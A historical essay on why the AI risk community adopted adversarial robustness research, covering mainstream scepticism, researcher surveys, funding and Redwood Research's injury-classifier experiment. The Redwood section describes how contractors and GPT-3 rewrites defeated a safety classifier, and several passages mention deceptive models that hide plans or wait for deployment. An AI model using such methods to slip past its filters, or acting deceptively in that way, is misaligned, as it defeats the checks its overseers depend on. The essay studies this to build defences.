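In the mid-2010s, many machine learning specialists thought that fears of superintelligence were silly. That explains why they ignored MIRI's reports, and it could have made it harder for people with those fears to learn skills that required the specialists' cooperation. It doesn't obviously explain why those people neglected mainstream papers. The formula for making an adversarial example works regardless of its discoverers' views on human extinction, and anyone could read it online for free.

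Contempt could still have slowed adoption in three ways. Researchers who expected ridicule may have left extreme risks out of their papers, so readers in the AI risk community couldn't see how the work bore on their concerns. Laboratories may have avoided hiring or working with people who talked about extinction, so those people never learned to run the experiments. Or the ridicule may have led the AI risk community to distrust mainstream researchers' judgement, including about which problems to study.

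These explanations predict different things. If the obstacle was mainstream researchers' silence about extreme risk, interest should have risen soon after somebody explained how their work related to it. If the obstacle was a lack of jobs and collaborators, people should have read the papers but been unable to build on them. If the obstacle was distrust, people should have cited mainstream work less on every topic.

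### Public remarks and the 2016 conference

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. His point was that people can't usefully prepare for a problem so remote. Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research, argued in those years that humans evolved the urge to dominate, and that machines would lack it unless engineers put it there. Bostrom's argument about the paperclip machine doesn't depend on such an urge.

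The AI risk community still used Ng's research. In its 2014 agenda, MIRI cited the paper on inverse reinforcement learning that Ng had written with Stuart Russell. Baidu also employed Dario Amodei while he was advising Open Philanthropy on the dangers of AI.

The White House and Carnegie Mellon University held a conference on AI safety on 27 and 28 June 2016. *Notes on the Safety in Artificial Intelligence conference*, by a participant who worried about superintelligence, describes an audience of 70 to 100 researchers, officials and contractors. Most talks were about making existing systems reliable, especially in vehicles and hospitals. The audience was amused when Eric Horvitz of Microsoft called superintelligence the "elephant in the room". Horvitz nevertheless told them that some experts worried about it and that scientists should respond to their concerns.

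Claire Le Goues of Carnegie Mellon wanted to deal with existing problems before discussing Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. People laughed when someone asked whether countries racing to build AI should go "slow and secure" or "fast and risky". Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute explained how a small error in a machine's values could lead to a very bad outcome. The audience listened politely, but nobody asked him about it in the panel that followed.

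Some speakers had a practical reason to avoid talk of extinction. Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon feared that a single accident could frighten the public into halting AI research that would save many lives. Andrew Grotto of the National Security Council compared AI with genetically modified crops, which had largely failed in Europe after a public backlash. People with these worries thought talk of extinction was not only wrong but also a threat to their funding.

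Despite the laughter, the speakers covered much that the AI risk community cared about and offered useful ideas. Horvitz discussed systems that short-circuit their own rewards, and several people talked about inverse reinforcement learning as a way to give machines values. Tom Dietterich, president of a leading association of AI researchers, said the field had given robustness too little attention. He wanted systems to withstand events their designers hadn't modeled, and suggested searching creatively for flaws. Amodei presented *Concrete Problems* and described the long-term worries as extreme versions of ordinary accidents.

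The participant admitted selecting moments about superintelligence, so the notes make the subject look more prominent than it was. They are also one person's impressions, based partly on conversations with about a dozen people from outside the AI risk community. Many in the audience worked in government, so the audience's amusement is only rough evidence of what machine learning researchers thought.

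### What researchers said when asked

A survey from the same year points to less hostility. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Katja Grace and colleagues approached the 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS in 2015. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, by AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, reports 352 respondents, or about 22%.

Together, the survey's respondents forecast a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They were mostly hopeful about the results. The median respondent gave a 25% chance to a good long-term outcome and 20% to an extremely good one, against 10% for a bad outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. Of the respondents, 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising AI's risks, while only 12%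 wanted less.

A 5% chance of something like extinction is far higher than the chance most people would give to overpopulation on Mars. The result doesn't prove that researchers were worried, because those who found the questions interesting were probably more likely to answer, and "the risks of AI" could include car crashes. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly everyone in the field held the risk community in contempt. Some researchers may have been more dismissive in front of colleagues than in an anonymous survey, and a few famous sceptics may have made the whole field sound more hostile than it was.

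Several well-known researchers publicly took the risk seriously. The most prominent was Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. In early 2017, MIRI reported in its newsletter that a number of top AI researchers had signed the Asilomar principles, a list of guidelines that includes cautions about superintelligence. At the conference that produced them, Soares sat on a panel with people from DeepMind, OpenAI and universities, and debated with LeCun. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US Department of Defense, had called claims of an existential threat from AI "at best uninformed", and MIRI quoted this in the same newsletter.

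### Papers that leave out extinction

In 2020 Critch and his co-author David Krueger wrote in *ARCHES* that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. This is a little surprising, since MIRI's first agenda was about superintelligence, but Soares and Fallenstein had spent most of it on mathematics. Critch and Krueger suggested four reasons for the gap:

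- Humanity's survival involves so many people, present and future, that it is a difficult goal for any one researcher to pursue.
- Computer scientists had no habit of writing about the harm their inventions might do.
- Most of the relevant work also helps with smaller problems, which make more concrete examples.
- The idea first became popular as science fiction, and sensational news reports put some academics off.

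Only the last of these reasons has much to do with contempt, and the others would have kept extinction out of most papers even if every reviewer had been sympathetic. A researcher who makes image classifiers more reliable can point to driverless cars, a use readers understand at once, and has little to gain from adding a speculative paragraph about human extinction. Critch and Krueger, discussing the habit of ignoring harm, quoted a group of computer scientists who in 2018 had compared people in their field to doctors who write only about a treatment's benefits. The group wanted reviewers to require an honest account of a project's likely harms, whether or not anyone feared superintelligence.

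Critch and Krueger offered these as possible reasons but didn't test them. The evidence is firmer for *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, because Hendrycks, one of its writers, later explained the omission. He and a co-author wrote in their 2022 post for effective altruists that the paper was for academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". The post and the paper give different reasons for working on many of the same problems.

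| Problem | Reason in the 2021 paper | Reason in the 2022 post |
|---|---|---|
| Making models honest | People can supervise a model better if it represents its knowledge accurately | A deceptive model could hide its plans until nobody could correct it |
| Teaching models human values | Companies and policymakers can give systems better goals than clicks or viewing time | A powerful system with badly specified goals could cause an existential catastrophe |
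| Stopping models from seeking power | One brief example of a goal that nobody intended | Power-seeking models could permanently disempower humanity |

In the 2021 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote of "long-term and long-tail risks" and illustrated the need for safety research with the crashes of two Boeing airliners and a sudden stock market collapse. They introduced adversarial robustness using the examples of intruders and malicious software that change their behaviour to avoid detection. Several pages later, under another heading, they made the same point Goodfellow had made in 2017, that learned goals must also withstand attack, without mentioning superintelligence.

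An appendix after the conclusion was more explicit about what they meant. It rated each problem's importance by how far progress would reduce the risk of "permanent catastrophes", a phrase that readers worried about extinction would easily recognise. Stopping systems from exploiting flaws in their goals got the highest rating, and adversarial robustness in general got the middle one.

At least one group of researchers, then, left existential risk out of a paper because they expected a poor reception, which made the paper's relevance harder to see. The omission may also have helped by persuading academics to work on problems they would otherwise have avoided. But this happened in 2021, and Hendrycks already cared about existential risk. The first researchers to write about adversarial examples had stated no interest in the subject. They wrote about what interested them, and there is no reason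 to think they were hiding a concern about existential risk.

When mainstream papers didn't discuss superintelligence, readers had to work out the connection themselves. Taylor and colleagues at MIRI had done this with one such paper by mid-2016, so the omission can't explain why MIRI did so little robustness research afterwards. It better explains why donors and new recruits were slow to take an interest in that research, since they were less able to see without help how a classifier misreading a digit related to a flawed reward model.

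### Jobs and joint projects

The evidence that hostility cost the community jobs or partners is thin. *Notes on the Safety in Artificial Intelligence conference*, written after conversations with insiders at the 2016 event, suggests that organisations such as MIRI might have been getting sidelined. According to the *Notes*, *Concrete Problems* seemed essentially similar to much of MIRI's work, in somewhat different language, yet mainstream researchers had received it much better. The *Notes* also suggest that a doctorate in computer science would probably help anyone raising long-term safety with such a sceptical audience.

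But the same writer was optimistic about funding. Government agencies had budgets of millions or tens of millions of dollars for suitable projects, and the writer thought it would not be difficult to design research that helped with long-term safety and that sceptical officials would still fund. The writer advised the AI risk community to cooperate. Its members should oppose misleading news stories about AI, make clear that they didn't want to cut research funding, concentrate on technical questions, and dress well.

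Mainstream researchers were also willing to take the community's money. Open Philanthropy reported that the Future of Life Institute received more than 300 applications for its 2015 grants, requesting nearly $100 million, or about fifteen times what it awarded. Some applicants were lawyers or economists, and some probably cared more about the funding than the cause. Even so, any embarrassment about being associated with people who feared superintelligence evidently didn't stop them from applying.

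This explanation also doesn't fit the fact that the AI risk community was slowest to do research on robustness. Researchers can study adversarial examples without mentioning extinction, because driverless cars and computer security are reason enough. If hostility had closed off certain subjects, robustness should have been among the easiest for the community to enter, and proposals about controlling a superintelligence should have been the hardest to pursue with mainstream colleagues. Yet Christiano, who was open about his worries about existential risk, got colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind to work on learning from human preferences.

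These documents contain no grant refusal, rejected job application or cancelled project showing that hostility blocked robustness research. People seldom publish such things, so this doesn't prove that it never happened. A student who heard a professor laugh at superintelligence may have gone to work on something else.

### Open Philanthropy questions the critics

Open Philanthropy could fund a lot of research, so it mattered whether its staff trusted mainstream researchers. In a 2015 account of its early thinking, Open Philanthropy said it had begun by trying to find out why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with arguments about AI risk. In early 2014, its staff spoke to senior researchers, including Russell, Dietterich and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon. They paused the inquiry when they learned of an upcoming conference on the subject, which they then attended.

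They looked hard for sophisticated arguments that the risks weren't worth preparing for, and found the ones they read largely unconvincing. They agreed with Russell that many critics missed the strongest version of the argument for taking the risks seriously. These critics wrote about conscious machines driven by negative emotions rather than the more serious worry, a machine that faithfully pursues a badly specified goal.

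Open Philanthropy's staff treated the Future of Life Institute's open letter less carefully. Many prominent machine learning researchers had signed it, but it was unclear how many meant to endorse the fear of losing control of advanced AI. The staff saw any such endorsement as a reason to take the danger more seriously. If the signers didn't mean to endorse the fear, the staff thought the people best placed to examine the danger weren't engaging with it, which was also a reason to prepare for it. By this reasoning, no motive for signing could have made the staff less worried. The reasoning also overlooks researchers who had thought about the danger, doubted it, and signed because they wanted AI to be reliable.

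Open Philanthropy, a major funder, heard the critics and discounted their opinion, as it might have if it distrusted them, but it still took advice from their field. Its scientific advisers were Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford, who both worked in machine learning. They recommended research on learning values, on calibration, on making a system's decisions easier to understand, and on keeping performance steady when the context changes. These topics cover most of the mainstream safety-relevant work of the time. Adversarial examples aren't listed separately, but distrust of the mainstream probably doesn't explain the omission, since two mainstream researchers drew up the list.

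The conference notes make the same distinction. The writer was surprised that nearly everyone there dismissed long-term AI safety, but none of them seemed to know the actual arguments, so their opinions barely changed the writer's views on the technical issues. The writer still recorded what they said about verification and robustness. One reader commented that the notes had raised their estimate of the probability of doom but, when asked, said this had not yet changed any of their decisions.

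Taylor's later doubts about choosing research to please outsiders come closest to distrust of mainstream technical judgement, but rudeness was not among Taylor's reasons. MIRI's 2016 agenda, which Taylor led, cites mainstream papers on all four lines of work.

### Researchers' views since then

Surveys still give very different impressions of what AI researchers think, depending on the question. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. Respondents described in their own words the one thing that worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment or control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at about 11%, followed by misuse and misinformation.

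In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer to one version of the question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority of respondents gave very large numbers.

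Both sets of results can be right. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, because it is already happening.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and leaves little room for other ways of thinking about risk. Dietterich, who had called for more robustness research at the 2016 conference, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of the questions assumed an existential-risk perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If other sceptics did the same, the results overstate the field's concern. About 14% of the researchers AI Impacts invited took part, and O'Donovan and colleagues analysed answers from only about 4% of the people they invited, so both samples may be unrepresentative.

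In the most recent survey, a much smaller one from October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers whether a self-improving system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30% found this very plausible, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% rejected it entirely, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said in 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that LeCun, by contrast, has put the risk at effectively zero. The paper's survey also found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts, much as the participant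 had suspected in 2016.

Mainstream opinion changed too late to explain why the AI risk community adopted robustness research. Many leading AI scientists signed a public statement about the risk of extinction in May 2023. By then, people in the community had worked on robustness for several years, and some had already beaten KataGo. In 2021, Hendrycks still expected academic readers to be unreceptive. The community therefore took up this research while much of the mainstream was still dismissive, so dismissal is unlikely to have been a serious barrier.

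Contempt might have caused delay in three ways. The best evidence is for silence about extreme risk, though most of that silence probably had more ordinary causes than fear of ridicule. The silence would have slowed the spread of interest among people who relied on others to explain a paper's purpose. Contempt could plausibly also have led to the loss of jobs and partners, but the only evidence is one participant's impression of being sidelined. Some people did distrust mainstream researchers about extinction, but they kept reading their papers and taking their advice.

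## How few people there were, and what changed as staff and money arrived

Perhaps the AI risk community couldn't have done more research on adversarial robustness even if its members had wanted to, because it was tiny and few of them had ever trained a deep network. The explanations so far assume that it could have.

In its early review of the field, Open Philanthropy put the annual budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million each. MIRI's budget had grown to $1.65 million by 2015 and $1.75 million in 2016. 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) put all funding for research on superintelligence risks at "well under $10 million a year". In 2017 Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe. He expected $9 million to be spent on it that year, about three times the 2015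 figure but less than a hundredth of what others spent on making AI more capable. Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* quotes a total of $9.09 million from Seb Farquhar, close enough to Wiblin's figure that both probably rest on the same data.

Some of these people worked on strategy, ethics or publicity rather than technical research. According to rough estimates from early 2017, MIRI had seven research fellows at the end of 2016. DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had just arrived, and OpenAI and Google Brain had perhaps one each.

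### What a dozen people could do

That makes 12 or 13 researchers at the four organisations. If a line of research needs three people working full time, they could have pursued four lines. But MIRI's seven mostly did mathematics, which leaves five or six people who regularly trained deep networks, enough for one or two lines.

The 2017 paper on learning from human preferences had six authors, about as many people as the three company laboratories had working full time on safety. The comparison is crude, because authors work on several projects at once and the Future of Life Institute was also paying academics. Still, it suggests that one ambitious experiment could occupy a large share of the community's researchers.

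People disagreed about whether money or staff was scarcer. The Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an interview with Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI, says the field had to make trade-offs because both funding and researchers were limited. Wiblin thought there was a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers, and suggested technical work to people who could complete a PhD at a top-20 computer science department.

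A later grant supports Wiblin's view. Open Philanthropy paid four researchers, including Jacob Steinhardt, $2,351 for the technology costs of studying robustness to attacks that a model's makers had not foreseen. The grant didn't cover their time, but it shows that a robustness project could cost very little if skilled people were available.

Such people took years to train. Christiano was an outstanding mathematics student who moved to Berkeley, worked on learning theory and wrote about AI safety independently before OpenAI offered him a job. In 2020, Leech still thought the field was short of people who could guide newcomers. An 80,000 Hours online group for AI safety had 400 members, almost all junior. Of the 94 people who had posted on the AI Alignment Forum since late 2018, Leech knew of only 37 who worked on the problem full time.

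The shortage explains why the community did little research, but not why it spent so much of its effort on learning from people. Attacking an image classifier took relatively little computation by the standards of 2015 experiments, since Goodfellow's formula needs only one step per image. A group with two or three capable experimenters could have tried it, so its members must have had some other reason for choosing different work.

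### Paying academics, from 2015

If a lack of staff was the obstacle, paying people who already had the skills should have helped. The Future of Life Institute did this early, through grants. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) announced the winning teams on 1 July. Elon Musk supplied most of the money, and Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* records a contribution of $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy.

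Three of the projects were about learning people's preferences by watching them, and one, led by Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon, was about systems that explain their decisions. Tom Dietterich received $200,000 for the project described in the Future of Life Institute's *Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation*. He wanted systems to recognise when they were failing to cope with a new situation. AI researchers had long used probabilities to handle known uncertainties, but Dietterich asked how a system could act cautiously around things its designers had never thought of.

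Percy Liang of Stanford received $255,160 from the Future of Life Institute for *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness*. Liang was concerned, among other things, that a self-driving system could do well in tests without having learned the human values behind the behaviour it copies. Two years later, Open Philanthropy gave Stanford $1,337,600 to support Liang and three graduate students until July 2021. It wanted technical progress, a supply of younger researchers and an established academic field.

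In 2018 Liang, Steinhardt and Aditi Raghunathan published a method for proving that a network can withstand small changes to its input. Finding exactly which change of a given size does the most damage is very hard, so they calculated an upper limit on the damage instead. If the network's output would still be correct at that limit, no change of that size can make it wrong.

So three years after the community paid a researcher to study failures, that researcher was working directly on adversarial robustness. But Liang already ran a machine learning group, and Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford and an adviser to Open Philanthropy. They might have written the paper without the grants. The money may have mattered more for the graduate students, who could learn from people who knew how to build and test a defence.

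### Company teams and shorter forecasts

In 2016, Open Philanthropy's leader, Karnofsky, announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI risk would be a major priority that year. *Timeline of AI safety* lists 2017 grants of $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI. The OpenAI grant alone was more than three times Wiblin's estimate of the whole field's spending that year.

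As the teams at OpenAI and DeepMind grew, people who worried about advanced AI came to work in the same offices as people who trained large networks. By 2018 some people from the two groups were writing about adversarial robustness together. Christiano and Catherine Olsson joined Goodfellow, Carlini and two others in writing a paper on "unrestricted" adversarial examples, which an attacker may build from scratch instead of slightly altering an existing input. Goodfellow had recommended a similar change of direction to alignment researchers a few months earlier.

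In 2018, Jonathan Uesato and three colleagues at DeepMind wrote about the danger of testing defences against weak attacks. Two years later, Uesato joined Krakovna, Legg and others in describing how AI systems exploit badly specified goals. This later work shows that at least one robustness researcher was working closely with people concerned about existential risk, though the 2018 paper doesn't by itself show that concern.

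In 2017, MIRI's senior staff shortened their forecasts for when advanced AI would arrive, partly because of AlphaGo. Within months, DeepMind's Go program had gone from losing to any professional to beating the best players. The staff were impressed by how few new ideas this had needed. If existing methods met so few obstacles in a game that seemed to depend on intuition, general AI might require fewer breakthroughs than they had thought.

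People who expect advanced AI sooner have a good reason to study the faults of deep networks, because there is less time for another kind of AI to replace them. At MIRI, a shorter forecast led to closer ties with company laboratories, including a joint project with DeepMind, but not to a visible programme on adversarial robustness. MIRI is therefore evidence that a changed forecast was not enough to prompt such work, though its secrecy weakens that evidence.

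The effect of forecasts is harder to test at the companies. People who moved to DeepMind or OpenAI in 2016 probably already expected deep learning to matter, so their forecasts and their new colleagues could have had the same effect at the same time.

### Grants for adversarial robustness

Open Philanthropy later began paying specifically for research on adversarial robustness. Each of these six grants was for three years.

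| University | Researcher | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Aleksander Madry | $1,430,000 |
| University of Washington | Ludwig Schmidt | $730,000 |
| Stanford | Dimitris Tsipras | $330,792 |
| Stanford | Shibani Santurkar | $330,792 |
| Carnegie Mellon | Zico Kolter | $330,000 |
| University of Southern California | Robin Jia | $320,000 |

When Open Philanthropy announced the largest grant, it called adversarial robustness "a means to improve AI safety" and filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. It used the same phrase for the grants to Kolter and Tsipras, and Good Ventures, a foundation that works with it, used the phrase for the grant to Schmidt. These short announcements don't explain how robustness would improve safety, so they show that Open Philanthropy accepted the connection, but not which argument persuaded it.

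*Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Shibani Santurkar)*, an entry in Longterm Wiki's public database, dates that grant to August 2021. The database gives the same month for the grant to Jia, which also covered unfamiliar inputs. It dates another Carnegie Mellon grant, $343,235 for research on adversarial examples, to July 2022. The seven grants total about $3.8 million. Open Philanthropy also gave Berkeley $1,145,000 for Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar to study robustness and interpretability.

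Most of the money went to people already prominent in mainstream robustness research. Madry, Schmidt and Tsipras had written one of the standard papers on adversarial training in 2017, and Santurkar had worked with Madry and Tsipras on a well-known paper about why adversarial examples exist. Open Philanthropy was paying for experts the community lacked, as one would expect if skills were scarce.

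Olsson, who had co-written a paper on adversarial examples with Goodfellow and Christiano, investigated at least four of these grants for Open Philanthropy, and so helped decide who got money to study the subject. The earliest dated grants came almost three years after that paper, so they can't have started the community's research on robustness. It is more likely that the research led to the grants.

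### Redwood's injury filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) is the clearest case of full adoption. Christiano proposed the project, and Redwood Research, the non-profit safety organisation where Ziegler and colleagues worked, paid for it. The paper cites Bostrom, MIRI's first agenda and the mainstream literature on adversarial training. Ziegler and colleagues presented it at the NeurIPS conference, where Szegedy's and Goodfellow's colleagues might have read it. The paper has 12 authors, about as many people as worked full time on technical safety at MIRI and the three company laboratories at the end of 2016.

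Redwood wanted to train a system that would never cause a catastrophe. As a harmless substitute, the researchers used a language model that read three sentences of a story and wrote the next, and they counted a sentence as a "catastrophe" if it introduced an injury to a character. A second model, the classifier, estimated the chance that each proposed sentence did this. If the chance was too high, the system threw the sentence away and tried another.

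Ziegler and colleagues first trained the classifier on 166,210 passages that people had labelled, most of them from fan fiction. They then attacked it in three rounds, adding the successful attacks to its training data each time.

- Contractors wrote passages by hand, looking for injuries to which the classifier gave a score below 5%.
- GPT-3, a large language model, reworded those passages. The researchers kept the versions that still fooled the classifier and had people check them.
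- Contractors rewrote violent passages with the help of a program that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score.

The highlighting in the third round used the gradient, as Goodfellow's formula does. But unlike a pixel, a word can't be changed by a tiny amount, so the program had to suggest whole words, and a person had to check that the injury was still in the text.

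With the program's help, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without it, the averages were 20 and 44 minutes. The final classifier's mistakes also seemed less serious. The worst of ten passages that fooled the original was about a character who had lost a hand, while the worst for the final version only implied that someone's father had died.

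On ordinary passages, adversarial training made no measurable difference. Among 100,033 new passages, 2,447 contained injuries, and every version of the classifier missed two or three. Most of this reliability came from a very strict threshold. The system rejected any sentence with a score above about 0.2%, which excluded roughly a quarter of the harmless ones. People still liked the sentences that got through about as much as unfiltered ones. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an interview with Filan, Ziegler agreed that such strict filtering was easier because a story can continue in many acceptable ways. A system that has to find one of a few good answers could not work well if it rejected so many of them.

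Ziegler wanted far greater reliability than academic researchers usually seek. A deceptive system might wait for a clear sign that people had put it to use, or it might fail at random so rarely that nobody noticed during training. Suppose it fails once in a million outputs and people check 50,000 of them. The chance that they see a failure is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the system then produces 200 million outputs in use, it will fail about 200 times, so Ziegler and colleagues deliberately looked for failures instead of relying on random tests.

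The results disappointed them. Ziegler told Filan that the classifier had become somewhat better at resisting the kinds of attack it had trained on, but that other attacks would probably still work. After the paper came out, a member of the team spent about 40 minutes using the rewriting program to produce a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.1% chance of containing an injury. Redwood then said publicly that its first announcement had been too positive. The researchers suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the contractors' habits rather than injuries in general.

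They also came to doubt their choice of task. A small model could miss an injury because it didn't understand the sentence, and a larger model might fix that without teaching anyone much about alignment. They wanted future experiments to use disasters that only a capable system could cause. The distinction between wrong goals and poor competence was an old one, but here it led researchers to improve a robustness experiment instead of avoiding the subject.

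### What language models changed

Redwood's experiment would have been much harder a few years earlier, when a small organisation would have had to train a capable model from scratch. The researchers instead downloaded a general language model with 304 million weights, adapted it into their classifier, and used GPT-3 to produce more attacks. Language models also let researchers describe a forbidden outcome in ordinary words, which made the connection between a failed classifier and a badly behaved machine easier to see than it had been with photographs.

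The timing is consistent with this having helped the research grow later, but not with it having started the research. Christiano, Olsson and Goodfellow wrote about unrestricted adversarial examples two years before GPT-3. In 2022, the year of Redwood's paper, Ethan Perez and colleagues used one language model to search for harmful answers from another. By 2026, when the best-defended chatbots had become hard to attack, companies needed robustness for their products as well as for distant risks.

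Interpretability was central to the community's plans before chatbots were common. Leech noted in 2020 that transparency was a core part of 6 of the 11 proposals for aligning general AI that Evan Hubinger had recently summarised. Language models didn't cause that early interest, although they gave researchers more capable systems to look inside.

The community kept growing. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, raised 80,000 Hours' estimate of full-time workers from 300 to 400, with a range of 200 to 1,000, and thought that about three quarters did technical research. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* includes an estimate of $111.2 million in grants for 2024, about 12 times Wiblin's figure for 2017, though Wiblin was estimating all spending, not only grants.

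### Which changes came first

Before the AI risk community did much robustness research, its general funding grew, more of its members worked alongside deep learning specialists, and MIRI shortened its AI timelines. Capable language models and the Open Philanthropy robustness grants with known dates came later, so they can explain why the research expanded but not why it began.

A rough comparison of MIRI with the company laboratories suggests that working beside people who already knew how to attack and defend networks mattered more than the size of the budget. In 2017 MIRI had more money than before, expected advanced AI sooner and planned to hire engineers, but it published almost nothing on adversarial robustness. OpenAI and DeepMind had money and many such people, and they published papers on it within about a year.

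The comparison can't isolate the effect of skill, because researchers at the organisations also wanted to study different things. MIRI's researchers preferred theory and kept much of their work private, while people who joined a deep learning company had already chosen experimental work. Someone who moved to OpenAI in 2016 or 2017 gained training, colleagues, computers and a reason to take deep learning seriously, all at once. In those years, people also encountered Goodfellow's 2017 talk and growing evidence that mainstream defences were failing. Dates alone can't show which of these persuaded anyone to work on robustness.
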